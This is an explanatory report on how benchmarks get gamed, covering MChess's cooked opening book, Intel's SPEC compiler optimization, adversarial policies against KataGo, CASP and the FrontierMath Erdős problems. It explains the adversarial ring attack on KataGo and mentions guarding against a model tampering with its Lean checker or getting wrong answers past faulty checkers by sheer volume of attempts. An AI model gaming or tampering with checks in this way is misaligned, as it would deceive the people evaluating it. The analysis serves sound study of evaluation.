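In the 1990s, when engines drew less often, a chess program could gain rating points by preparing for the other programs on a rating list. The list that mattered to buyers was SSDF's, which the Swedish journalist Göran Grottling started in 1984, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling*. SSDF's members connected two computers and let the programs play at tournament speed, with two hours for the first forty moves. Each program used its own opening book, a store of moves that it played without calculating.

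On the September 1996 list, MChess Pro 5 stood second with 2418 points, 2 points behind Genius 3. The next month, Ed Schröder, who wrote the competing program Rebel, accused the makers of MChess of having "cooked" its opening book. He made the charge in *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (Schröder, 1996), a post on the online discussion network Usenet. He said that Sandro Necchi, who edited the MChess book, watched rival programs play until one made a losing move, and then stored the winning reply. A program without a learning function would repeat the mistake whenever the position came up. In Schröder's example, Genius castles on move 11, which loses the game. MChess's stored moves continued to move 19, by which time it could announce a forced mate.

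Schröder ran his own matches on identical computers. MChess beat Genius 3 by 7.5 to 2.5, Rebel 6 by 13 to 1 and Hiarcs 3 by 19 to 0. These scores come from a competitor. The 19 to 0 result is also less impressive than it looks, because MChess had White in every game and Schröder later said that 17 of the games were repeats. That count is hard to reconcile with his own log, which contains six different evaluations at the point where MChess left its book.

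Grottling answered in the same discussion with SSDF's figures, which provide an independent check. By then SSDF had also tested MChess against newer versions of the three rivals. All of these programs ran on the same type of processor and played MChess twenty times:

| Rival | Rival's SSDF rating | Points for MChess Pro 5 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Genius 3 | 2420 | 13 |
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 16 |
| Hiarcs 3 | 2380 | 16.5 |
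| Genius 4 | 2409 | 10 |
| Rebel 7 | 2412 | 8.5 |
| Hiarcs 4 | 2392 | 6.5 |

The three older versions and the three newer ones have almost the same average rating, 2405 and 2404. MChess should have scored about 52 per cent against either group, but it scored 76 per cent against the older versions and 42 per cent against the newer ones. It played as if it were 200 Elo points stronger than the first group and 60 points weaker than the second. Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs, said that the older versions had been the main competition when MChess Pro 5 came out. The newer versions were, more or less by accident, fresh test items, and most of the advantage disappeared against them.

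MChess's preparation may not explain the whole drop, because its rivals may have prepared as well. Necchi replied that every book editor did it, including those of Hiarcs 3 and Rebel 8. Uniacke denied ever doing so and said Hiarcs 4 simply had a larger and more varied book.

There was also disagreement about how much the preparation raised a program's overall rating. Marty Hirsch, the programmer of MChess, had said that it mattered less than people expected, because a rating was based on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder estimated the gain at 100 points or more. When Grottling recalculated the list without the 170 games against Genius 2, Genius 3, Rebel 6 and Hiarcs 3, MChess fell by 32 points, from second place to ninth.

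Grottling thought 32 points was small, almost within the margin of error. Schröder thought the figure was too low because the prepared lines also worked against other programs, whose games were still in the calculation. Both have a point. Hirsch was right that a large field of opponents dilutes preparation against a few of them. But the top nine programs were within 40 points of each other, so even the diluted effect was enough to decide which program a buyer saw near the top.

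Hirsch denied that he and Necchi hunted for other programs' mistakes, and said that they stored only lines they believed to be objectively strong. That is hard to reconcile with a stored line that includes a blunder by Genius. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, suggested an innocent-looking way to get such lines, which was to connect MChess to a rival program and let its learning function keep whatever won. Hirsch also said that MChess had finished ahead of Genius, Rebel and Hiarcs in two contests against Finland's national team. If so, it was strong even against players who were not in its book.

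SSDF did not change its rules in response. Grottling said that some programmers had prepared lines against their main competitors for more than ten years, and that an opening book was part of a program's strength. He thought only the programmers could solve the problem, and recommended varied books and learning functions that avoid a line after losing with it. Schröder wanted SSDF to stop counting repeated games. Grottling answered that MChess's losses could repeat too, so removing repeats would leave the percentages about the same and only widen the margins of error. That holds if wins and losses repeat equally often, which is doubtful when one program learns and its opponent doesn't.

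Other participants proposed that the testers choose the openings themselves. One suggested using about fifty starting positions, each played twice with colours reversed, and changing the set for every round of tests. Another wanted the positions kept secret. Pohl's tests now work much like this, with a randomly chosen opening for each pair of games. Schröder came to see some merit in the old system. In the 2024 argument about unbalanced openings, he suggested that CCRL and CEGT start a list "in SSDF style" with opening books and learning, so that weaker engines could defend themselves better.

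### Closed pools and trained opponents

A rating can mislead even when nobody prepares for particular opponents, because it compares only players who are connected through their games. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, played most of his rated games against other inmates. By 1996 his US Chess Federation rating had reached 2702, among the highest in the country, though few people believed he played at that level.

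With K at 20, a player gains only 1.8 points for beating someone rated 400 points lower, but one with a steady supply of such opponents can do it repeatedly. New inmates also added points to the group when they received their first ratings, then lost some to the established players. Critics accused Bloodgood of arranging results. He denied it and said he had warned the federation about the effect of closed pools. Either way, his rating was weak evidence of how he would do against grandmasters outside the prison, whom neither he nor his opponents regularly played.

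The board game Go is a more troubling case, because KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, could beat top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) kept KataGo fixed and trained another program, the adversary, by rewarding it for beating KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

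It did so without playing Go well, and human amateurs could beat it. In its main attack, it lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

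KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the formula gives each player a single number and so cannot represent a cycle. In ordinary play such cycles are weak enough to ignore, and the ratings predict well how a program will do against more opponents of the usual kind, which may be all that most users need. Someone who expects an opponent to search for the program's weaknesses needs a different test.

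Defending against this attack was hard. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against three kinds of improved program. KataGo's developers had trained one on positions from the original attack, and a new adversary beat it in 91 per cent of games. Another, which the researchers trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, lost 81 per cent of games to a fresh adversary. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent. The defences often worked against the attacks that their makers had seen, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. In benchmark terms, the training had overfitted to the known attacks.

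### Users who want something other than wins

Most people who use a chess engine do not enter it in tournaments. Some use it to check their own games, and strength is close to what they need because a stronger engine usually finds better moves. One of Rebel's customers wrote in the 1996 discussion that he ignored tournament results and wanted the strongest engine he could get for testing opening ideas. Others want an entertaining opponent. Pohl keeps a separate ranking of playing style, which rewards sacrifices and quick wins. Of the ten programs in his 2026 matches, Stockfish 16 ranked first in style and last in strength.

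A learner may want an opponent that plays like a person. Programmers can weaken a strong engine by limiting how far it looks ahead, but the weakened engine tends to mix excellent moves with mistakes that no human would make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) instead built Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on games from the website Lichess. Each network learned from the games of players in a different rating band, from about 1100 to 1900, to predict the move that a player at that level would make, whether or not the move was good.

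Maia matched about half of the human moves, while weakened versions of Stockfish matched at most about 40 per cent. Each Maia network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near the level it had trained on. A network that imitates a player rated 1100 has to make that player's mistakes, and training it to win more games would remove those mistakes.

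## Real programs as processor tests: SPEC CPU

Stockfish is now also one of the programs in SPEC CPU 2026, the latest version of a processor benchmark that computer makers use to compare servers. Each computer runs a fixed set of programs, and its score depends on how quickly it finishes them. Since the programs include a Python interpreter, a database and a compiler, a computer that runs them faster should also be faster at work people want done.

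The benchmark comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* lists Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Arm and Dell among its backers, so the companies whose products SPEC tests are also involved in the testing.

### From test loops to applications

Early processor tests were often short programs written for the purpose. Dhrystone, from 1984, repeats a loop whose mix of operations imitates ordinary software. In its overview of the 2026 benchmark, SPEC describes how such tests can go wrong. Suppose a test runs a loop a billion times but never prints the result. The *compiler*, which translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, may leave out the whole loop because it doesn't affect the output. The computer will then seem a billion times faster.

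Printing and checking the answers solves that problem, but a collection of low-level operations still may not represent anyone's work, so SPEC prefers tests derived from real applications.

SPEC distributes the applications as source code with fixed inputs, and the tester chooses the compiler and its settings. ServeTheHome, a website about servers, therefore calls SPEC CPU as much a benchmark of compilers as of hardware. A good compiler might produce a program that keeps a number inside the processor instead of repeatedly fetching it from memory, or that applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Users benefit from this as much as from a faster chip if their software was compiled with the same compiler.

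### How one program moves the score

For each program, SPEC divides the time on an old reference machine by the time on the tested machine. In the "rate" suites, which measure throughput, the tester runs many copies at once and multiplies the result by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, the reference machine ran one copy of an Othello program in 638 seconds, and another machine ran four copies in 294.95 seconds. The second machine's ratio is 4 × 638/294.95, or 8.65.

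The score for a suite of *n* programs is the geometric mean of their ratios:

**score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)**

The reference times cancel when one compares two machines, so a different reference machine would change every score but not the relation between them.

In March 2023, the manufacturer xFusion tested a server with two Intel Xeon processors on the ten integer programs of SPEC CPU 2017. The ratios in the SPEC report range from 149 for a compression program to 580 for a program that generates sudoku puzzles, with a geometric mean of 282.

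If one of *n* programs becomes *s* times as fast and the others stay the same, the score rises by a factor of s^(1/n). Doubling the speed of one program out of ten multiplies the score by 2^(1/10), or 1.072, which would have raised xFusion's score from 282 to 302. A fivefold speed-up would have raised it to 331. Either change could put a server ahead of a close rival, although nine of the ten programs would run no faster.

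Every program has the same weight, whether or not a buyer uses anything like it. SPEC acknowledges the resulting task gap, advises buyers to test their own applications if they can, and says that no standard benchmark can replace doing so. It also found that scores on the 2017 and 2026 suites are only loosely correlated. Both suites take their programs from real applications, so evidently two suites can do this and still test different work.

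### Rule 1.4

Compiler developers can read the source code of every SPEC program. They could therefore make a compiler recognize one of them and give it special treatment that no other program receives. Rule 1.4 of SPEC CPU 2017 is meant to stop this. In its run and reporting rules, SPEC (2020) treats a published result as a claim that the methods behind it

- generate correct code for a class of programs larger than the SPEC suites;
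- improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suites;
- have the vendor's recommendation for a specified class of that kind;
- are generally available, documented and supported; and
- are safe, if the tester used them for a "base" score.

In this report's terms, the second condition allows task fitting and forbids item fitting. A developer may study the SPEC programs, find a slow code pattern in one, and make the compiler handle that pattern better wherever it occurs. SPEC admits that a legitimate optimization that happens to help its programs is sometimes hard to distinguish from one aimed only at them.

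Other rules make narrow tuning harder. Compiler options may not refer to the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines. For a "base" score, all programs in the same language must use the same options, apart from a few that a program needs to run. For a "peak" score, the tester may choose different options for each program. The compiler may also use measurements from a trial run on a smaller training input, but not on the input that SPEC times. This resembles holding out test data in machine learning, except that compiler developers also have the timed input.

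SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, but it reviews the results that companies submit for its website. Testers must disclose the hardware, compiler and settings, and customers must be able to obtain them, so that others can repeat the test. If a company publishes a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can request the complete record, which must be available within ten working days.

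Repeating the test confirms the score but not compliance with rule 1.4, because a compiler that recognizes a program once will recognize it again. An engineer can check compliance by changing the program's input, compiling a newer version of it, or trying a different program that does similar work. If the compiler's advantage over others disappears, the optimization is probably too narrow. These checks are the equivalent of fresh test items. The engineer can also inspect the instructions the compiler produces.

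### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

One of the ten integer programs is Xalan-C++, which converts documents from XML, a format for structured text, into web pages and other formats. SPEC calls it 523.xalancbmk_r in the rate suite and 623.xalancbmk_s in the speed suite, which runs a single copy.

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to the results of servers tested with certain versions of Intel's compiler, including the xFusion result above. It had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to improve these two benchmarks through a narrowly applicable transformation. SPEC cited rule 1.4 and said it would publish no more results that used the optimization. It kept the old results and their scores in its database for historical reference.

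According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC added notes to more than 2,600 results, mostly for fourth-generation Xeon processors. The affected compiler versions were 2022.0 through 2023.0. Intel had removed the optimization before the notes appeared. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports that version 2023.2.3, which manufacturers generally used to test the next generation of Xeons, no longer had it.

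The best available estimates of the effect come from Phoronix, a website about Linux and computer hardware. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes them as 9 per cent on the integer speed score and about 4 per cent on the integer rate score. If the optimization affected only one program out of ten, the formula above gives a speed-up on that program of 1.09^10, or about 2.4 times, in the speed suite and 1.04^10, or about 1.5 times, in the rate suite. By this estimate, xFusion's ratio of 449 for xalancbmk would have been about 300 without the optimization, and its overall score about 271 instead of 282. These figures are rough, because raising to the tenth power magnifies any error in the original estimates.

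ServeTheHome compared two servers with 60-core Xeons from successive generations with nearly identical core designs. The newer one, tested with the later compiler, was faster on nine of the ten programs, as expected from its higher clock speed, but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

The same pattern appears in a result that SPEC (2025) published for a newer xFusion server with software from April 2024:

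| Program | Marked result, 2023 | Later result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl interpreter | 190 | 230 |
| GCC compiler | 227 | 244 |
| Route planning (mcf) | 473 | 477 |
| Network simulation | 182 | 192 |
| XML conversion (xalancbmk) | 449 | 394 |
| Video compression | 551 | 647 |

The two servers have different processors and ran different numbers of copies (64 and 48), so the table illustrates the drop but doesn't measure the optimization's effect.

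TechRadar asked Intel and SPEC for comment, but neither replied immediately, and SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation. A ServeTheHome reader suggested, as "pure conjecture", that the optimization might have been useful for similar code in other programs and that Intel might have removed it because it caused security problems. This is harder to believe because SPEC said the compiler used knowledge of the dataset as well as the code. A transformation that depends on the test documents may not help even people who run Xalan on their own documents.

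Another reader, commenting on the Tom's Hardware article, independently argued that either these tests were useless or Intel had optimized its compiler for the work they predict. MChess did beat Genius 3, and Intel's compiler did speed up an XML converter, but a particular gain on a test can be useless elsewhere even when the test consists of useful work.

Drawing the programs from real work didn't prevent item fitting, because there were only ten and compiler developers had the code and inputs for years. The bug reports in SWE-bench are also fixed and public, though there are more of them. The effect of item fitting on the SPEC score was fairly small, since the other nine programs made up nine tenths of it. But a few per cent can matter when buyers compare similar servers.

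### The earlier case of matrix300

SPEC had faced a related problem with its first suite, from 1989. One of its ten programs, matrix300, did little except multiply matrices with 300 rows and columns. Compiler developers made it several times faster by reordering the multiplication to work on small blocks of numbers that fit in the processor's fast cache memory. SPEC dropped the program from its next suite, in 1992.

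Working in blocks is a legitimate technique that also speeds up other programs with large matrices, so much of the gain on matrix300 was real for people who do that kind of calculation. But matrix300 was so simple that this one technique affected almost all of its running time, which rarely happens in a large application. The suite's mean rose by far more than most users would gain, so this was mainly a task gap. Replacing matrix300 with more representative programs was a sensible remedy, though it would not have been enough against a compiler that recognized the replacements.

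### A stricter rule for 2026

The SPEC CPU 2026 rules forbid "benchmark specials", meaning methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to independently written software. They also specify how to test for benchmark specials. The 2017 rules used the phrase only in connection with numerical accuracy.

A method is a benchmark special if it recognizes a SPEC program by something like its name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the program or its input, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program before compilation. Going by SPEC's description, Intel's optimization would probably meet the third condition.

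A vendor can also clear a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, widely used program by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on and off. SPEC must be able to review the program's source code and inputs. If a method meets both the test for a special and the test for clearing it, or neither, SPEC considers further evidence. For example, adoption by the developers of an open-source compiler counts in a method's favour.

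This is a considerable improvement on rule 1.4, because it replaces a vendor's claim about a wider class of programs with a measurement on one of them. But it only requires some benefit outside the suite, not one of similar size. Suppose an optimization speeds up one SPEC program by 50 per cent and an independent program by 2 per cent. It passes if it has none of the forbidden features. In the new integer rate suite, which has 14 programs, it would multiply the score by 1.5^(1/14), an increase of about 2.9 per cent, even if most other software gained nothing.

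SPEC also explicitly allows testers to try many combinations of compiler settings and keep the fastest. This selects settings by score, but a base score must use the same settings for the whole suite, which limits how closely they can be tuned to any one program.

The new suites also include new programs. SPEC dropped Xalan, and the programs it kept from 2017 have newer code or different inputs. SPEC stops accepting results for the 2017 version on its website six months after announcing the 2026 version. Replacing the suites removes any advantage tied to the old code and data, but this happens after nine years, whereas Stockfish's developers play new games for every proposed change.

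### When the tested program has many users

Suppose a compiler recognized the main loop of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, and made it 30 per cent faster. CPython is in the 2026 integer rate suite, and many people use it. If the speed-up also worked on their scripts, it would be useful, even though it helped no other program.

A buyer whose servers run Python all day would gain 30 per cent, while the score would rise by only 1.9 per cent. A buyer who runs databases would see the same rise in the score and gain nothing. Whether the optimization counts as item fitting therefore depends on what the score is supposed to represent. If it represents Python scripts, the test has led to a real improvement. But buyers use a SPEC score to represent demanding programs in general, and by that standard the optimization has mostly just made one test item faster.

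SPEC's insistence on independently written code is stricter than a Python user needs, but it suits a single score for buyers with very different software. A vendor who claims to help Python users could support that claim by publishing separate timings for the current release of CPython, on scripts that don't come from SPEC. SPEC's own copy of the interpreter wouldn't be enough, because SPEC edits the applications to run on many kinds of computer and warns that its copies may perform differently from the public versions.

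## Tests whose answers nobody has yet: protein structures and open mathematical problems

Intel's compiler could exploit SPEC's programs because SPEC had published them years earlier. A developer can't tune a system to a test's answers if nobody has those answers yet. Biologists have run such a test since 1994. Mathematicians now have one too, and the answer to a single question on it may matter more to them than the total score.

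### Predicting structures before their release

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape may take months or years. A program that computes the shape from the sequence saves them much of that work.

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests programs that predict protein structures. CASP (2026) describes the latest round, CASP17. From May, laboratories told the organizers about structures they were about to determine, and the organizers gave out the proteins' sequences. More than 100 research centres sent in predictions. As the measurements arrived, independent assessors compared them with the predictions. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.

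The main accuracy score for a single protein is the *global distance test*, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and looks at one backbone atom in each amino acid, the alpha carbon. It finds the largest share of these atoms that it can bring within 1 ångström of their measured positions, then repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

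**GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4**

If the shares are 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent, the GDT is about 84. A prediction with one badly misplaced loop still scores for the rest of the chain. GDT ignores the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and are often the main parts a drug molecule touches.

According to CASP, programs first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018. Two years later, at CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. The organizers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Earlier systems were at most 60 per cent accurate, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

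DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the protein structures that scientists had already determined. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* puts their number at roughly 170,000, determined over about fifty years. Training on everything available was task fitting because the contest's own structures were not yet public. It would cause contamination on a benchmark with public answers.

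The contest also gives developers little feedback. A team learns its scores months after it submits its predictions, and the next round has different proteins. The team therefore can't keep adjusting its program to the same few dozen proteins, the way Blum and Hardt's attacker adjusted her lists of answers.

Some of the contest's proteins resemble known ones, which makes their structures easier to predict. This gives the programs no unfair advantage, since a biologist with a new protein can use the same known structures. It is a problem only if her protein resembles known ones less than the contest's proteins do.

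### The rounds after AlphaFold 2

By CASP16, in 2024, the best groups differed little in how well they predicted single proteins. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan and Grishin (2025) call the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved". A domain is a compact part of a protein that usually folds on its own, and they found no target whose fold the predictors missed. In CASP's *Groups Analysis*, the four top-ranked entries have average GDTs between 87.1 and 87.6 on 84 domains. The leader scored above 80 on 69 of them and below 40 on only one. AlphaFold's 92.4 in 2020 was a median on different proteins, so these lower averages don't show that programs had become worse.

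The programs did much worse on complexes, in which several proteins join together. More than 30 per cent of the complexes in CASP16 were highly challenging, particularly those made up of an antibody and the molecule it binds. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of these right, although most groups had built on versions of AlphaFold. For RNA, CASP found that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly when nobody had measured a related structure.

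The organizers saw a plateau in these results, so they chose hard categories for CASP17 and asked laboratories for immune complexes, membrane proteins, very large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives. A lower average than in 2024 would therefore not show that the programs had become worse.

The CASP17 conference met in Rome at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, credits a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with several first places, including those for single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their candidate structures.

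The information came from the Tianjin centre, and Mao and Yang give ranks but no scores. A group could have ranked first on the hard complexes in 2024 and still got most of them wrong, so ranking first on immune complexes doesn't show whether a drug company can rely on the predictions.

### Drug molecules unlike the training data

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, or *ligand*, sits in a pocket on a protein's surface. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the structure of the protein and the ligand together, which chemists call co-folding. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on a set of 2,600 protein-ligand complexes they called Runs N' Poses. Laboratories had released all of these structures after the programs' training data ended, so the programs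 had not trained on them.

They also measured how closely each complex resembled those in the training data. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line with resemblance, to about 20 per cent for the least familiar ligand positions, according to the trade article IPT's *Co-Folding Models*. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs "largely memorise ligand poses from their training data". An abstract of the study on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, adds that the problem was worst for ligands the programs had seen in only one pocket, and that they did moderately better on ligands that bind to many proteins.

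Average accuracy on such a set depends on how many familiar complexes it contains. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the set, has 2,073 complexes sorted by a similarity score from 0 to 100. The table adds success rates that follow a straight line. The first comes from IPT's summary, and the rest are invented.

| Similarity to training data | Complexes | Assumed success rate, in per cent |
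|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 76 | 20 |
| 20 to 30 | 106 | 30 |
| 30 to 40 | 149 | 40 |
| 40 to 50 | 272 | 50 |
| 50 to 60 | 301 | 60 |
| 60 to 70 | 364 | 70 |
| 70 to 80 | 328 | 80 |
| 80 to 100 | 477 | 90 |

At these rates, a program would succeed on 66 per cent of the whole set. If a laboratory's complexes all belonged in the first row, the program would succeed on 20 per cent of them.

"Memorise" means something different here from what it meant in the experiments with leaked mathematics problems. The co-folding programs were not trained on the test complexes, so the item gap was zero. The problem is a task gap, and its size depends on the user. A chemist who makes small changes to a known drug works mostly with familiar complexes, so the training helps her. A team looking for the first drug against a little-studied protein should expect much less help. A cut-off date ensures that the test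 items are not in the training data, but they may still closely resemble complexes that are.

A later study found better results. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on 489 ligands in a SARS-CoV-2 protein, using structures determined after the training cut-offs. Each program placed more than half of the ligands to within 2 ångströms. A reviewer thought that its analysis of ligand similarity dealt with the worry about memorization, but noted that the programs missed rare changes in the protein's shape. Since every ligand bound to the same protein, the study is weak evidence of how well the programs handle unfamiliar pockets.

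Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, discusses two newer programs, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3. Both did impressively on several other benchmarks, but on Runs N' Poses they still struggled with complexes that differed from the training data.

CASP's single-protein scores are therefore good evidence for a biologist who wants the overall shape of a stable protein with known relatives. Biologists often need this, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures. The scores are weak evidence about antibodies, drug binding or how a protein moves between shapes. CASP has separate categories for these, so users can look up the one closest to their work. CASP has also found that the programs' estimates of their own accuracy are consistently reliable, which helps users decide which predictions to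 check in the laboratory.

Even within a category, the contest can include only structures that some laboratory managed to measure. Biologists most need predictions for proteins whose structures no experimental method can determine, and nobody can score those predictions.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned 68 conjectures from the site into a benchmark for Epoch AI, an organization that studies progress in AI.

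Bloom had earlier criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of the ones AI systems had solved were obscure and turned out to need only small changes to known techniques. For the benchmark, he chose problems whose solution would earn a human mathematician a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, one of his favourite topics.

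Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which any two different selections have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the doubling continues to *n* numbers, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Some other sets of *n* numbers with this property have a smaller largest number, and Erdős asked whether the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Examples can't prove that it must, so a program can't grade an answer by checking a few cases.

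The benchmark therefore requires a formal proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core, checks every step. To guard against cheating, a second program, Comparator, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, leaves the definitions unchanged and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator runs in a separate container and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

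A correct proof could still settle the wrong question if someone mistranslated the problem into Lean. Fifty of the statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain.

The scoring rule is also stricter than most mathematicians would be, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail if it runs out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another famous Erdős problem, about unit distances between points, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The benchmark may therefore understate models' mathematical ability.

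To exclude published solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom used only conjectures with no known proof or disproof as of August 2026. A model whose training data ended before then can't have learned a solution that appeared after. During the test it has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or before. An old paper might contain a forgotten solution, but this is less likely for problems that mathematicians have studied for decades.

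Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1 during this run, by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the test software underestimated the cost. At the actual prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

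They then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and other changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

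All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

### When one answer is the goal

Someone who wants to know whether Erdős was right about problem 1 has no reason to mind that Astra needed several attempts. If a developer trained a model on that problem alone and ran it ten thousand times, the model might be useless for everything else, but any proof it found would be just as good. This would be an extreme case of fitting a model to a test item. But the goal here is to solve these particular problems, so people who want the answers lose nothing if the skill doesn't carry over to new ones.

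The scoring rule needs to be more reliable when developers can put unlimited effort into a benchmark. If a checker wrongly accepted one bad answer in a thousand, a developer who submitted a thousand independent bad answers would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Lean makes such errors very unlikely. They are a greater concern in an earlier Epoch benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which asks for objects such as graphs or polynomials and has a purpose-built checking program for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two of the benchmark's problems in July 2026 because their checkers were not good enough at detecting correct solutions. Epoch AI sells access to these checkers and lists OpenAI as the only buyer. A developer who tries thousands of candidates against a sound checker is doing mathematics, but if the checker is faulty, a wrong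 answer may pass before the developer finds a correct one.

Mathematicians usually hope that a proof will settle the problem and also contain an idea they can use elsewhere, but Lean doesn't check for such ideas. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have yet to digest them properly.

When researchers can spend any amount of effort on one problem, the number of problems solved is a poor guide to whether the next one will be. Astra's 2 out of 68 is a success rate, because the budget was fixed and Epoch reported every failure. If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. By contrast, the 5 out of 68 depends on how much Epoch chose to spend and on which problems.

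Astra's average success rate is not very informative. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems in the table and in none of its 172 attempts at 56 of the others. The overall rate is about 7 per cent, but if every attempt had independently had a 7 per cent chance of success, the chance of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would have been about one in seven million. Some problems were within Astra's reach but most were not, and its record on one problem is little help in predicting whether it can solve another.

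The count kept rising after September, reaching 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Solving a quarter of the set in three months is remarkable, but the figure is not any model's success rate, because the list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, with or without AI. "Successes are announced and failures are not," the mathematician Terence Tao says of such evidence in general, in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote.

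An open problem is also a useful target only until someone solves it. A later model whose training data includes the proof of problem 74 can raise its score by reproducing that proof, but mathematicians gain nothing. Epoch plans to drop problems solved before a model's training data ended and to compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave 51 of the 68 problems. Every model Epoch had tested by then would score zero on those 51, because any problem it had solved would have been dropped.

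## Language models trained on the test task: MMLU and GSM8K

Most benchmarks for language models use questions with known answers. A developer can raise a model's score on these benchmarks by training it on similar questions, without using the benchmark questions themselves. Researchers have studied the effect of this training most closely on MMLU and GSM8K, probably the two most influential benchmarks between 2022 and 2024.

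MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects with multiple-choice questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints a question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The correct option out of four is "appeal to ignorance". GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps to solve. A problem might ask how much change a girl gets from $20 after buying three notebooks at $4 each and a pen at half the price of a notebook.

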